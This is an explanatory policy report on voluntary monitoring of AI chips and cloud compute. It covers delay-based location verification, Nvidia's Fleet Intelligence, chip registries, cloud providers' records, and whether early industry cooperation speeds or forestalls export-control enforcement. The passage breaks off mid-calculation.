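# Voluntary compute monitoring before AI regulation: does early industry cooperation speed later enforcement?

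## What is compute monitoring, and what would it mean for enforcement to come sooner?

Compute is the computation used to train and run AI systems, and the word can also mean the chips that supply it. Compute monitoring means tracking where those chips are, who controls or rents them, and how much computation they do. Most of the current pressure for it comes from US export controls. Chinese companies need a licence to buy the most advanced American AI chips, but chips have reached them without one. An older reason for monitoring is to know who is training the largest AI models. The companies that design, sell and house AI chips already hold much of this information, and some have started to collect more before any law requires it. That could help regulators enforce a later law sooner, but it could also persuade legislators that no law is needed.

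### What makes chips easy to track

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms once they are published, but a chip that one company is using is unavailable to others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case for governing AI through compute on this difference. Whoever physically holds a chip can stop everyone else from using it, if only by unplugging it. Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the relevant size (above roughly 100 megawatts) existed in 2023.

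Few firms design or make the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips of its own design, which a tracking scheme run by Nvidia would not cover.

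Compute is also measurable in use. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second, while the compute that goes into training a model is a total. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the sum that a cloud provider would do for each customer:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

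A customer who rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) uses about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with that much compute would be above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act places extra requirements on a model, but below the 10^26 threshold at which President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains both thresholds and gives the standard counterexample, AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can but took less than 10^23 operations to train. A government that monitored only big clusters would not detect a dangerous model of that size.

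### Where a chip is, who has it, and what it is doing

Avellar and Grunewald divide the checks a government might want into end-location, end-user and end-use. The division matters because different companies hold the records for each kind of check.

Nvidia knows who first bought a chip, but often knows little about where it went next. It sells to some end customers directly, but also to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro and to distributors, who supply a scattered network of smaller resellers. Avellar and Grunewald write that under the present US rules, Nvidia is not responsible for a chip that a reseller passes on unless it knows that the reseller means to divert it, though Nvidia is not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out. Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user not authorised to have it. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification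 is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The best record of a chip's current location is the data centre operator's inventory, but in a diversion case the operator's word should not be taken on trust.

Remote attestation gives the chip designer a way around this. Modern AI chips carry a cryptographic key. A chip can use its key to sign a statement of its identity and software state, then send the statement to a distant server. The server can time the reply to estimate roughly how far away the chip is.

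The main tool for identifying who has a chip is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which establishes who a customer is, and who owns that customer, before and during a sale or rental. Exporters and resellers run these checks for sales, and cloud providers run them for rentals. Sales records alone would give a badly wrong picture of who is using AI compute, because the leading developers mostly rent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) estimates that cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a registry of owners would list Amazon for chips that Anthropic rents from it.

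Use is the hardest of these to establish from outside. Cloud providers have billing records and logs of which customer had which chips and when. Heim and colleagues point out that internet traffic is another clue, because a cluster answering users' requests needs a constant connection, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. The chips could also provide more information. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, memory accesses and power draw, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). None of this reveals what a model is for, so the provider mostly has to ask the customer. A customer can also split its work among several providers, so that each sees only a modest total. Avellar and Grunewald think provider audits would need a system for sharing information between clouds, like the one banks use against fraud.

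Whatever a scheme tracks, its value depends on coverage, the share of relevant chips or operators that it includes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same point about a possible international agreement, where checks on how chips are used only work to the extent that the monitored chips make up the world's stock. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's total in January 2026 at over 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that weights each chip by its speed relative to an H100. Even if every GPU in Nvidia's scheme counted as three H100s, coverage would be about 2%. Coverage could be a good deal higher for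 smuggling, where the relevant stock is only the chips that leave the United States and excludes, for example, those in Google's American data centres.

### From optional to compulsory

"Voluntary" covers a range of arrangements that put very different amounts of pressure on the companies involved. From loosest to tightest:

- An optional feature. Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in December 2025 as a tool that customers could install, chiefly to manage their own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.
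- A public pledge. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has announced that it is developing an assurance framework to make the end use of compute more transparent.
- An industry standard. Trade in sustainable commodities has certification schemes, which attest that every firm along a supply chain follows common rules. AI chips had no system of accredited auditors to do the equivalent when Avellar and Grunewald wrote.
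- A condition of sale, which a supplier imposes on customers by contract. At the end of November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to run Fleet Intelligence. It has not said what happens to one that refuses.
- A licence condition. Foreign data centres that hold a standing US authorisation to receive chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.
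- A mandate, meaning a legal duty with penalties. The Chip Security Act would oblige chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the US government when they suspect diversion. In early December 2026, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported, congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

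Everything down to the condition of sale is voluntary in the sense that matters here, because no law requires it and a company may decline or leave without legal penalty. The condition of sale is harder to classify than the others, since a neocloud in Singapore that needs Nvidia's chips has little choice but to accept it, though Nvidia could drop the requirement next year. The licence condition is also hard to classify, because it has legal force but applies only to those who want the licence.

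### Four intervals

"Does early cooperation speed enforcement?" is too vague to answer as it stands, because enforcement is the last of several steps and cooperation can speed up some while slowing others. It helps to split the wait into four intervals: the time to a law, the time from the law to a detailed rule, the time to build the means of compliance, and the time to working enforcement, when a regulator can find a violation and punish it.

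The Chip Security Act gives a sense of how long the steps toward enforcement can take. It was introduced in May 2025 and was still not law some nineteen months later. The March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a critique by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise. As for the time needed to build monitoring, Avellar and Grunewald consider only methods that companies or regulators could have in place within about a year.

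The last interval is easy to forget, because inspectors can still be fooled by fake hardware after a country has a law, a rule and a full set of inventory records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for it for 2027 would be enough. They also describe a 2026 indictment alleging that men affiliated with Super Micro set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China, and that one of the men posed as a law-firm assistant during the inspection.

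The intervals can overlap, because companies can build monitoring systems before there is a law. This is the whole case for early cooperation, but an early start doesn't guarantee earlier enforcement. In a hypothetical country, chip companies could do nothing until the law and the rule are in force. If they start early instead, they save a year of building, but legislators think the problem is being handled and take two years longer to pass the law. Enforcement then begins a year later than if the companies had waited.

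| Interval | Companies wait | Companies cooperate early |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a law | 2 years | 4 years |
| Law to detailed rule | 1 year | 1 year |
| Building the means of compliance | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Time to working enforcement | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Total | 5 years | 6 years |

In this example, cooperation did what its supporters hoped, but enforcement still came a year later than it would have without cooperation. Cooperation brings enforcement forward only if it saves more time after the law passes than it adds before. Here it could save at most three years, even if every step after the law became instantaneous, while the delay before the law has no limit because the law may never pass.

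Cooperation might equally shorten the wait for a law by showing legislators that monitoring works. It can also affect how much a law can require. The text that Rehman quotes directs Commerce to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so Commerce can require a method that companies have already tested but may not be able to require one that nobody has tried. Because laws differ in strength, the dates they take effect don't by themselves show which path is faster. A fair comparison would measure how long each path takes to reach the same duties at the same coverage.

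### Preparing the law or forestalling it

One of two competing hypotheses about the net effect is that early cooperation prepares enforcement. Companies find out which methods work and install them, and the regulator then only has to make existing practice compulsory. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a version of this argument. It recommends that regulators at first let each company choose its form of location verification, and that BIS decide after a testing period whether to mandate particular methods. However, CSET's trial would take place under a flexible rule, so companies would have to take part. Whether a purely voluntary trial would be as informative is an open question.

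The rival hypothesis is that early voluntary cooperation by companies makes a law less likely, later or weaker. This can happen even if nobody is acting cynically, because a legislature has limited time and gives lower priority to problems that industry seems to be handling. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that Nvidia made its announcement about neoclouds days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due at a Senate hearing. The Reuters report in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* suggested that the announcement could help address some of lawmakers' concerns, but the bill still advanced that week.

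Some kinds of evidence would help show whether voluntary cooperation prepares the way for enforcement or forestalls it. If it prepares the way, we would expect detailed rules to borrow the voluntary schemes' methods and record formats, participating companies to comply well before the deadline, and early prosecutions to rest on data from the schemes. If it forestalls enforcement, we would expect legislators to cite the schemes when they drop or soften a bill, companies to let the schemes lapse once the threat of regulation has passed, and coverage to stay thin among the customers most likely to divert chips. Evidence of lobbying is weak support for either view. Rehman notes that the deadlines in the Chip Security Act grew longer between May 2025 and March 2026 and assumes that industry pressure was the reason. Even if that is right, a company can lobby for a longer deadline whether or not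 it monitors anything.

The order of events is also weak evidence. A company may well start to cooperate because it expects a law, and then a law would follow the voluntary scheme even if the scheme had no effect. Stronger evidence would come from pairs of cases where the threat of legislation was similar but the amount of cooperation differed, with dates for each of the four intervals.

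## What can chip makers track without a law?

Early cooperation can only speed up enforcement if companies build something that a regulator could later require. For chip makers, the main candidate is location verification, which means checking, by technical means or by inspection, that a chip is in a country where it may legally be. The technical version needs some servers and software, and a secret key that recent AI chips already carry. It doesn't need a law, but customers must install the software and leave a network connection open.

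### How a reply time sets a maximum distance

In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, prefers to locate a chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message, because nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. IAPS advises against relying on a chip to report its own GPS position. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to fake, and they may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Researchers at the University of Texas once used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing a problem. Position estimates based on a chip's internet address, or on nearby wifi and phone masts, can also be manipulated.

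An unsigned implementation plan that builds on the IAPS paper and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out how this could work in practice. Its core is a short exchange:

1. Whoever runs the scheme rents servers at known places, which the plan calls landmarks.
2. A landmark sends the chip a fresh challenge, typically a random number, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs a reply with a key held in its hardware.
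4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, checks the signature and converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old reply and play it back from somewhere closer to the landmark. The signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip. Most GPUs can't handle the network exchange themselves, so the server's CPU (its general-purpose processor) does it for them. Under the plan, the CPU must only pass on messages that the GPU has signed. If the CPU had a copy of the key, it could answer from one place while the GPU worked in another.

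Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. This gives the limit:

maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 8 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,600 km there and back, so the chip is within 800 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds for that round trip. Even if the operator's connection carried signals at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be 1,200 km, less than half the distance to Shenzhen.

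### Why delay cannot prove that a chip is far away

If the reply had taken 30 milliseconds instead, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away. That range around Singapore includes both Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur, so the chip might be in China, or it might be close to Singapore on a slow connection. Internet traffic waits in queues and takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km instead of the straight-line distance of about 7,500 km, because it goes through Stockholm and Munich. An operator could also delay a reply on purpose. A slow reply is therefore very weak evidence of where a chip is, whereas a quick one shows that it is near a landmark.

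The method therefore lets owners prove a claim about where their chips are. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would fail to prove that it is in Malaysia, or would stop responding, but the method would not show that it is in Shenzhen. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended software for this purpose, which would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. Enforcement agencies would then learn which devices had gone missing and which exporters had handled them (CNAS 2025). The usual ways of disguising a location online would not help a smuggler much. According to the implementation plan, sending traffic through another country normally adds delay, which widens the area where the chip could be.

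It is harder to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Seoul and the Chinese port of Qingdao are only about 600 km apart, so a landmark in Seoul would have to receive a chip's reply in under 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. More landmarks help, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Studies cited in the plan located machines to within about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and about as precisely in the United States with 450. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks. Much of the suspected smuggling runs through Southeast Asia, and according to the plan, internet providers in places with less developed infrastructure sometimes send domestic traffic abroad and back. Accuracy there would have to be tested separately.

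The time limit can also be set more or less strictly. To prove that it is within 1,000 km, a chip has 10 milliseconds to answer if the scheme assumes fibre speed, but only 6.7 if it assumes the speed of light in a vacuum. Nobody can beat the stricter limit with a better cable, but more honest chips will miss it. IAPS tried real ping times and thought that honest chips might fail in more than half of cases under the stricter limit. The implementation plan instead calibrates its limit from measurements. Its landmarks time messages among themselves, and a curve fitted to the results gives a maximum distance for each delay, so that about 95% of the observations fall within it. Since real connections are slower than the theoretical maximum, this considerably narrows the area where the chip could be. However, the result is a statistical estimate that will sometimes be wrong, whereas the simple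 formula at vacuum speed gives a limit set by physics.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The most widely deployed tool of this kind is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia first offered as an option and now requires some foreign customers to use. Nvidia (2026) describes it as a service for monitoring data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a program, called the agent, on each GPU server. The agent sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. According to its documentation, *Fleet Intelligence Agent*, the agent uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and under 1% of the CPU.

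Most of what the agent collects is for maintenance. It records power draw, temperature, how busy each chip is, memory bandwidth, the health of the links between chips, and errors that warn of failing parts. The inventory of machines and remote attestation are the valuable parts for export control. Nvidia's attestation service compares a GPU's signed statement with a reference copy to confirm that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

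Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Nvidia. Hopper includes the H100, which Transformer found vendors openly selling at a market in Shenzhen. Fleet Intelligence can collect an H100's temperature but can't verify which H100 it is. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) refers to demonstrations of delay-based location verification on H100s, so the limitation is probably in the product and not in the chip.

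Nvidia has published less about location. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, which retells a Reuters report from December 2025, quotes an Nvidia official describing a feature that would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of an article in The Register, gives a similar account. The software does not use GPS, and it sends Nvidia readings, including network delay, that are signed with the chip's built-in certificate. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will check location during audits, or when the requirement will take effect.

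The missing details affect how far the evidence can be trusted. A delay timed by Nvidia's server is good evidence, but one that the customer's machine measures and reports is only as reliable as the software on that machine. Nvidia's product announcement also mentions "compute zones", groups of machines that the customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. If a zone is just a label that the operator chooses, it is an inventory record and no more trustworthy than the operator.

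Reports conflict on who can see the data. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that Nvidia can see if its chips turn up in regions where they are not permitted. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. Both could be true if Nvidia hosts the data but lets customers decide what to share, which would fit Nvidia's description of the data as "customer managed". Foreign neoclouds can apparently use the system to show BIS inspectors what they have and where it is. This helps inspectors check a cooperative operator, but one with something to hide would have reason to share as little as the contract allows.

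Still, the software exists. Nvidia was privately demonstrating the location feature by December 2025 and made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. If Congress passed a location law in 2027, Nvidia would not have to start by designing a software agent, persuading data centres that it was safe to run, and finding out what broke.

### Inspections, inventories and registries

A delay check works only when a chip has power and a network connection, so it gives no information about a chip in a crate or a warehouse, where a diverted chip is likely to change hands. Inspectors can look in the crate, but they are scarce, and a count is accurate only for the day it is made. Jensen Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer, by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. According to Tom's Hardware, US and Singaporean authorities have been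 investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion, which the company denies.

Inspections work better with attestation. A serial-number sticker is easy to copy, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme, but a dummy server can't sign a challenge with a key it doesn't have. An inspector who had asked every machine for a signed reply could have quickly told the real servers from the fake ones.

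Inventories have a different weakness, which is that they can leave out machines. Fleet Intelligence can automatically update an operator's list of chips, but only for machines on which the operator has installed it. Finding a missing machine requires comparing that list with one held by someone else. A chip registry would provide the second list. IAPS describes it as a central record of each chip's unique number, its buyer and the country where it should be. If the registry showed that 10,000 chips had gone to a Malaysian company and only 9,000 could be verified as near Kuala Lumpur, an investigator would have 1,000 serial numbers to ask about. Mobile phones already have a similar system, in which networks can refuse to register a phone whose unique number is on a list of stolen handsets.

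Nvidia could keep part of such a registry on its own, since it assigns the serial numbers and knows the first buyer. Tracking a chip through later sales is harder. Nvidia's contracts could require distributors to report, and distributors could require the same of resellers, but a shell company that plans to disappear won't care about breaking a contract. CNAS suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. That would not take a new act of Congress, but it would make reporting mandatory.

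Chips can also check whether neighbouring chips are still there. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that do this regularly. The checks show that a group of machines has stayed together, but not where it is, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group at once to avoid detection. This method might suit a large cluster whose location an inspector has already confirmed.

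### What it would cost

IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme based on delay would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It could be this inexpensive because cloud companies already rent out servers all over the world and the chips need no new parts. As a rough check, suppose a landmark costs $50 a month to rent. The 80 landmarks of the European study would then cost $48,000 a year, and the 450 of the American one $270,000. Over three years, the larger network would use about $800,000 of the budget, while the smaller one would leave most of it for engineers. The estimate is therefore plausible for a scheme that concentrates on the countries with the highest risk of smuggling, but tight for a worldwide one.

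$1 million would come to about $10 for each of the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. The smuggling that the scheme is meant to deter involves much larger sums. Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) cites a 2025 Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips was circulating on China's black market, though it adds that nobody knows for sure how common smuggling is. US prosecutors have charged smuggling rings with trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. The scheme would be cheap if it stopped even a small part of this trade.

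Besides the expense of running the servers, customers must install and approve the software, and somebody has to follow up each failed check, which could easily cost more than the landmarks. Nvidia charges GPU operators nothing for Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, so the customer's expense is mostly staff time. Making the hardware harder to tamper with would be a bigger undertaking. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, acknowledges that this would probably take significant further research and development. An amendment on the House Rules Committee's website (2026) would have the government assess possible security mechanisms for chips and analyse what each would cost.

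### The industry's objections

The most damaging objection to tracking software is that it is a backdoor, a hidden way for Nvidia or the US government to get into a customer's machines. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting over "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) records the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed that the company's chips could be located and shut down remotely. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software, it replied that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The software agent only reads data and can't change how a GPU runs, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check.

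This is a fairly good answer for the agent, because outsiders can inspect the code that runs on their servers, though not what happens to the data once it reaches Nvidia's cloud. A location check based on a timed reply to a landmark shows that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of the landmark, but not what the chip is doing. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy each GPU is. A customer who worries about confidentiality has better reason to object to this telemetry than to the location check.

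The kill-switch worry is harder to dismiss, because some supporters of location checks do want chips to react when they fail one. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip that could not verify its location. The implementation plan suggests throttling as an incentive to comply, once thorough testing has shown the system to be accurate and secure. A delay check requires none of this, but a customer in Jakarta or Riyadh may still wonder what the next software update will add. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, has responded to a related comparison with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. It points out that the bill explicitly forbids such backdoors. A voluntary scheme offers only the company's word, so on this point a law might reassure customers more than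 Nvidia can.

A second concern is that tracking could weaken security even if no one intends it to. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that any feature that makes chips report home gives attackers a new target, and that a database of chip locations could expose sensitive sites. Every extra networked program does add some risk, but security specialists cited by TRT World think location can be verified without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality. A design that only answers signed challenges from a short list of landmarks would add less risk than one that continuously streams detailed telemetry. The database is the more serious problem, and whoever holds it will have to protect it.

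Hoefer also warns of false positives, and IAPS's ping trials suggest that chips at their declared locations would often fail a strict test. The implementation plan proposes that landmarks take about 20 measurements and use the fastest, and that the system flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. This deals well with temporary congestion, but if the route is always long, the scheme needs a closer landmark or information from the internet provider about how the traffic travels. There may be fewer separate cases to investigate than the number of failed checks suggests, because all the chips in a building normally share a connection. If 10,000 GPUs in one data centre fail together, an investigator has only one building to look into. False alarms would be a strong objection to disabling chips automatically, but a much weaker one to using failed checks to decide where to send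 inspectors.

Some data centres, particularly military and other sensitive ones, have no connection to the internet. Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode that saves its data to local files. These files can serve as an inventory, but they are not evidence of location because they can't show how quickly a chip answered a landmark. For isolated sites, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to periodic on-site audits, which the bill would allow in this case. A company could claim to be isolated to avoid remote checks, so the audits would have to be at least as strict as those checks.

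The remaining objection is that customers may avoid chips that report on them. Beijing's reaction suggests that this risk is real. TRT World reported that when President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy them, given the scrutiny of tracking features. IAPS replies that location checks could help international trade, because governments that can see where chips are have less need for broad export bans. This could be a good deal for a buyer in Malaysia, but only if Washington relaxes its licence rules in return for the monitoring, and chip makers can't make it do so.

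### How much cheating it could withstand

IAPS sorts potential cheats by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. A simple check is enough for a large American company, which has little to gain from cheating and a reputation to lose. Shell companies and firms linked to hostile governments may spend a good deal but still want to stay hidden. State agencies may spend heavily and not mind being discovered. IAPS expects delay-based checks to deter most adversaries from trying to fake a location, but accepts that sophisticated ones could still manipulate the results with specialised infrastructure.

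Physical access is a particular problem because a chip's owner can take it to a laboratory. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that a capable adversary might extract the signing key, so that a reply would no longer prove which chip sent it. They propose instead identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but it has only been tested on a small scale and is far from ready to be a product.

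The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a large data-centre project could evade location tracking only by faking the locations of many thousands of chips, which is much harder than faking one. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, told Marketplace that location tracking could effectively deter smugglers. That seems right for the middlemen who now resell servers with little risk of being caught, but it is less convincing for a government that wants a few hundred chips for a weapons laboratory.

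### What needs new hardware, and what needs consent

A chip maker could do most of this with chips it has already sold. Software can add the delay check wherever the chip has a suitable key and security functions. Hardware changes would mainly make cheating harder or the location estimate more precise. The need for the customer's agreement is a more common obstacle, as the table shows.

| Function | Possible on chips already sold? | What the customer must do |
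|---|---|---|
| Inventory and telemetry | Yes, from Hopper onwards in Fleet Intelligence | Install the agent and keep it running |
| Signed proof of identity and software state | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin in Fleet Intelligence | Install the agent and allow attestation |
| Delay-based location check | Probably, through a software update | Accept the update and open the firewall to the landmarks |
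| Registry of chips | Yes, with no change to the chip | Nothing at the first sale, but report later moves and resales |
| Site inspection | Yes | Let the inspectors in |
| Authenticated satellite positioning | Only with extra equipment | Install an antenna |
| Strong resistance to physical tampering | No, it needs new chip designs | Buy the new chips |

Every function in the table except recording the first sale depends on the customer doing something, which is a serious weakness if the customer is a smuggler. Jacobs thinks that an opt-in tool is unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control, because operators can decline to use it. If every exported chip had to report once a week, a missed report would be suspicious, but when reporting is optional, a chip that doesn't report may have been smuggled to Shenzhen or may belong to a bank that doesn't like sending data to Nvidia. Honest customers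 who enrol still help a little, because investigators can stop looking at their chips, but investigators had the least reason to suspect those customers.

Even a perfect location check would miss some of the computing power that export controls aim to restrict. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and a tracking scheme run by Nvidia would not cover any of them. Renting chips is another way around a location check. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running services for an American company or might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would respond to a landmark equally fast in both cases, so somebody would have to ask the company that rents it out which one it is.

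## What can cloud providers record and report without a law?

Cloud providers' billing records already show which customer had which chips and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that this makes compute providers natural go-betweens for AI regulators, much as banks are for the authorities that fight money laundering. Their term "compute provider" covers cloud companies and firms such as Meta that run data centres mainly for themselves. They give these companies four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Providers already do much of the securing and record keeping for commercial reasons, but verification and enforcement are worth much less without a public rule.

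### Four roles, with and without legal authority

As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. It guards the building, keeps firmware up to date and separates customers' machines, while customers manage their own passwords and access rules. Providers need no legal authority to do this, but the quality of their security varies. Heim and colleagues thought a careful provider and a careful customer could together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests GPU clouds, considers security poor at most neoclouds. A law could set a minimum standard, as US rules already do for data centres that hold health or defence data.

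Cloud providers record who uses their machines and how much, so that they can bill customers, plan capacity and catch fraud. They could also publish anonymous totals, which would show a government how demand for compute is growing. Giving officials a named customer's records is harder, and providers mostly do it in response to a warrant or another enforceable request. A law could require them to report large training runs without being asked, and could set how long they keep records and in what format.

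A provider acting as a verifier checks what customers claim. It can require in its contracts that anyone renting a large cluster say what it is for, and then compare the answer with how the customer uses the cluster. If a customer says it is running a finished model for the public, but its machines exchange hardly any data with the internet for two months, the provider can ask for an explanation. Without a law, a provider can only check customers against their own statements and its own terms. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could hold back chips until a developer proves it has notified the government of a large training run, but that only makes sense where developers have a duty to notify.

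Enforcement is technically simple because the provider controls the machines. Providers already close the accounts of customers who break their terms, and they could add AI safety rules to those terms. For a lesser breach, they could stop one job or reduce the customer's allocation. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can end access to a rented chip at any time, while an exported chip can't be recalled. But a provider's contract can't stop a customer from renting elsewhere. Heim and colleagues think the US government would need new powers to make providers halt a training run, along with formal rules on when to do so and an appeals process.

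### What a provider's records reveal

Heim and colleagues studied what providers collect by reading privacy policies from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and from three smaller firms, CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and FluidStack. They also interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. That evidence is now more than two years old, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also concludes that providers' existing data cover the main things a regulator would need. The table shows what each kind of record is useful for.

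| Record | What it reveals | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses, login times | Who pays, and apparently from where | Who really controls the customer, since customers can fake much of this |
| Type and number of chips | The most compute the customer could use per second | Whether the chips are busy |
| Hours of rental | The most compute the customer could have used in total | How the customer divided it among jobs |
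| Network layout and traffic between servers | Which chips could work on one job, and often whether they did | What the job was for |
| Power draw and chip activity | Roughly how hard the chips worked | What they worked on |

The numbers of chips and hours are the most reliable of these records, because a customer can hardly falsify them and still get the machines it wants. But providers don't normally look at a customer's code, training data or model, so they can't tell a chatbot from a protein-design tool.

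Even recognising a training run takes some inference. A large run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and moves data between them in regular patterns. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise such patterns, reaching 95% accuracy at telling apart ten types of AI model on a public MIT data set of over 3,000 GPU jobs. Heim and colleagues warn that such results may not hold on commercial clouds, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers are more varied. A 5% error rate is also high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer. A provider with 200 large jobs a year would misclassify about ten. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare their workloads, using the classifier to check the declarations, and having staff look into unclear cases.

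A customer could try to hide a training run by using an inefficient algorithm or leaving some of the chips' capacity idle. This would work against some classifiers, but a frontier training run costs tens of millions of dollars, so wasting even a quarter of the compute would be expensive.

Providers also can't always get the more detailed measurements. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which they control all the software. The provider still runs the network and can meter the power, but it may not be able to read the activity counters inside the chips. Power use is a rougher measure of the work done because it doesn't rise in proportion to it.

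### Estimating the compute behind a training run

Suppose that a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations per second and, on average, reaches 40% of that speed. The formula from Avellar and Grunewald then gives:

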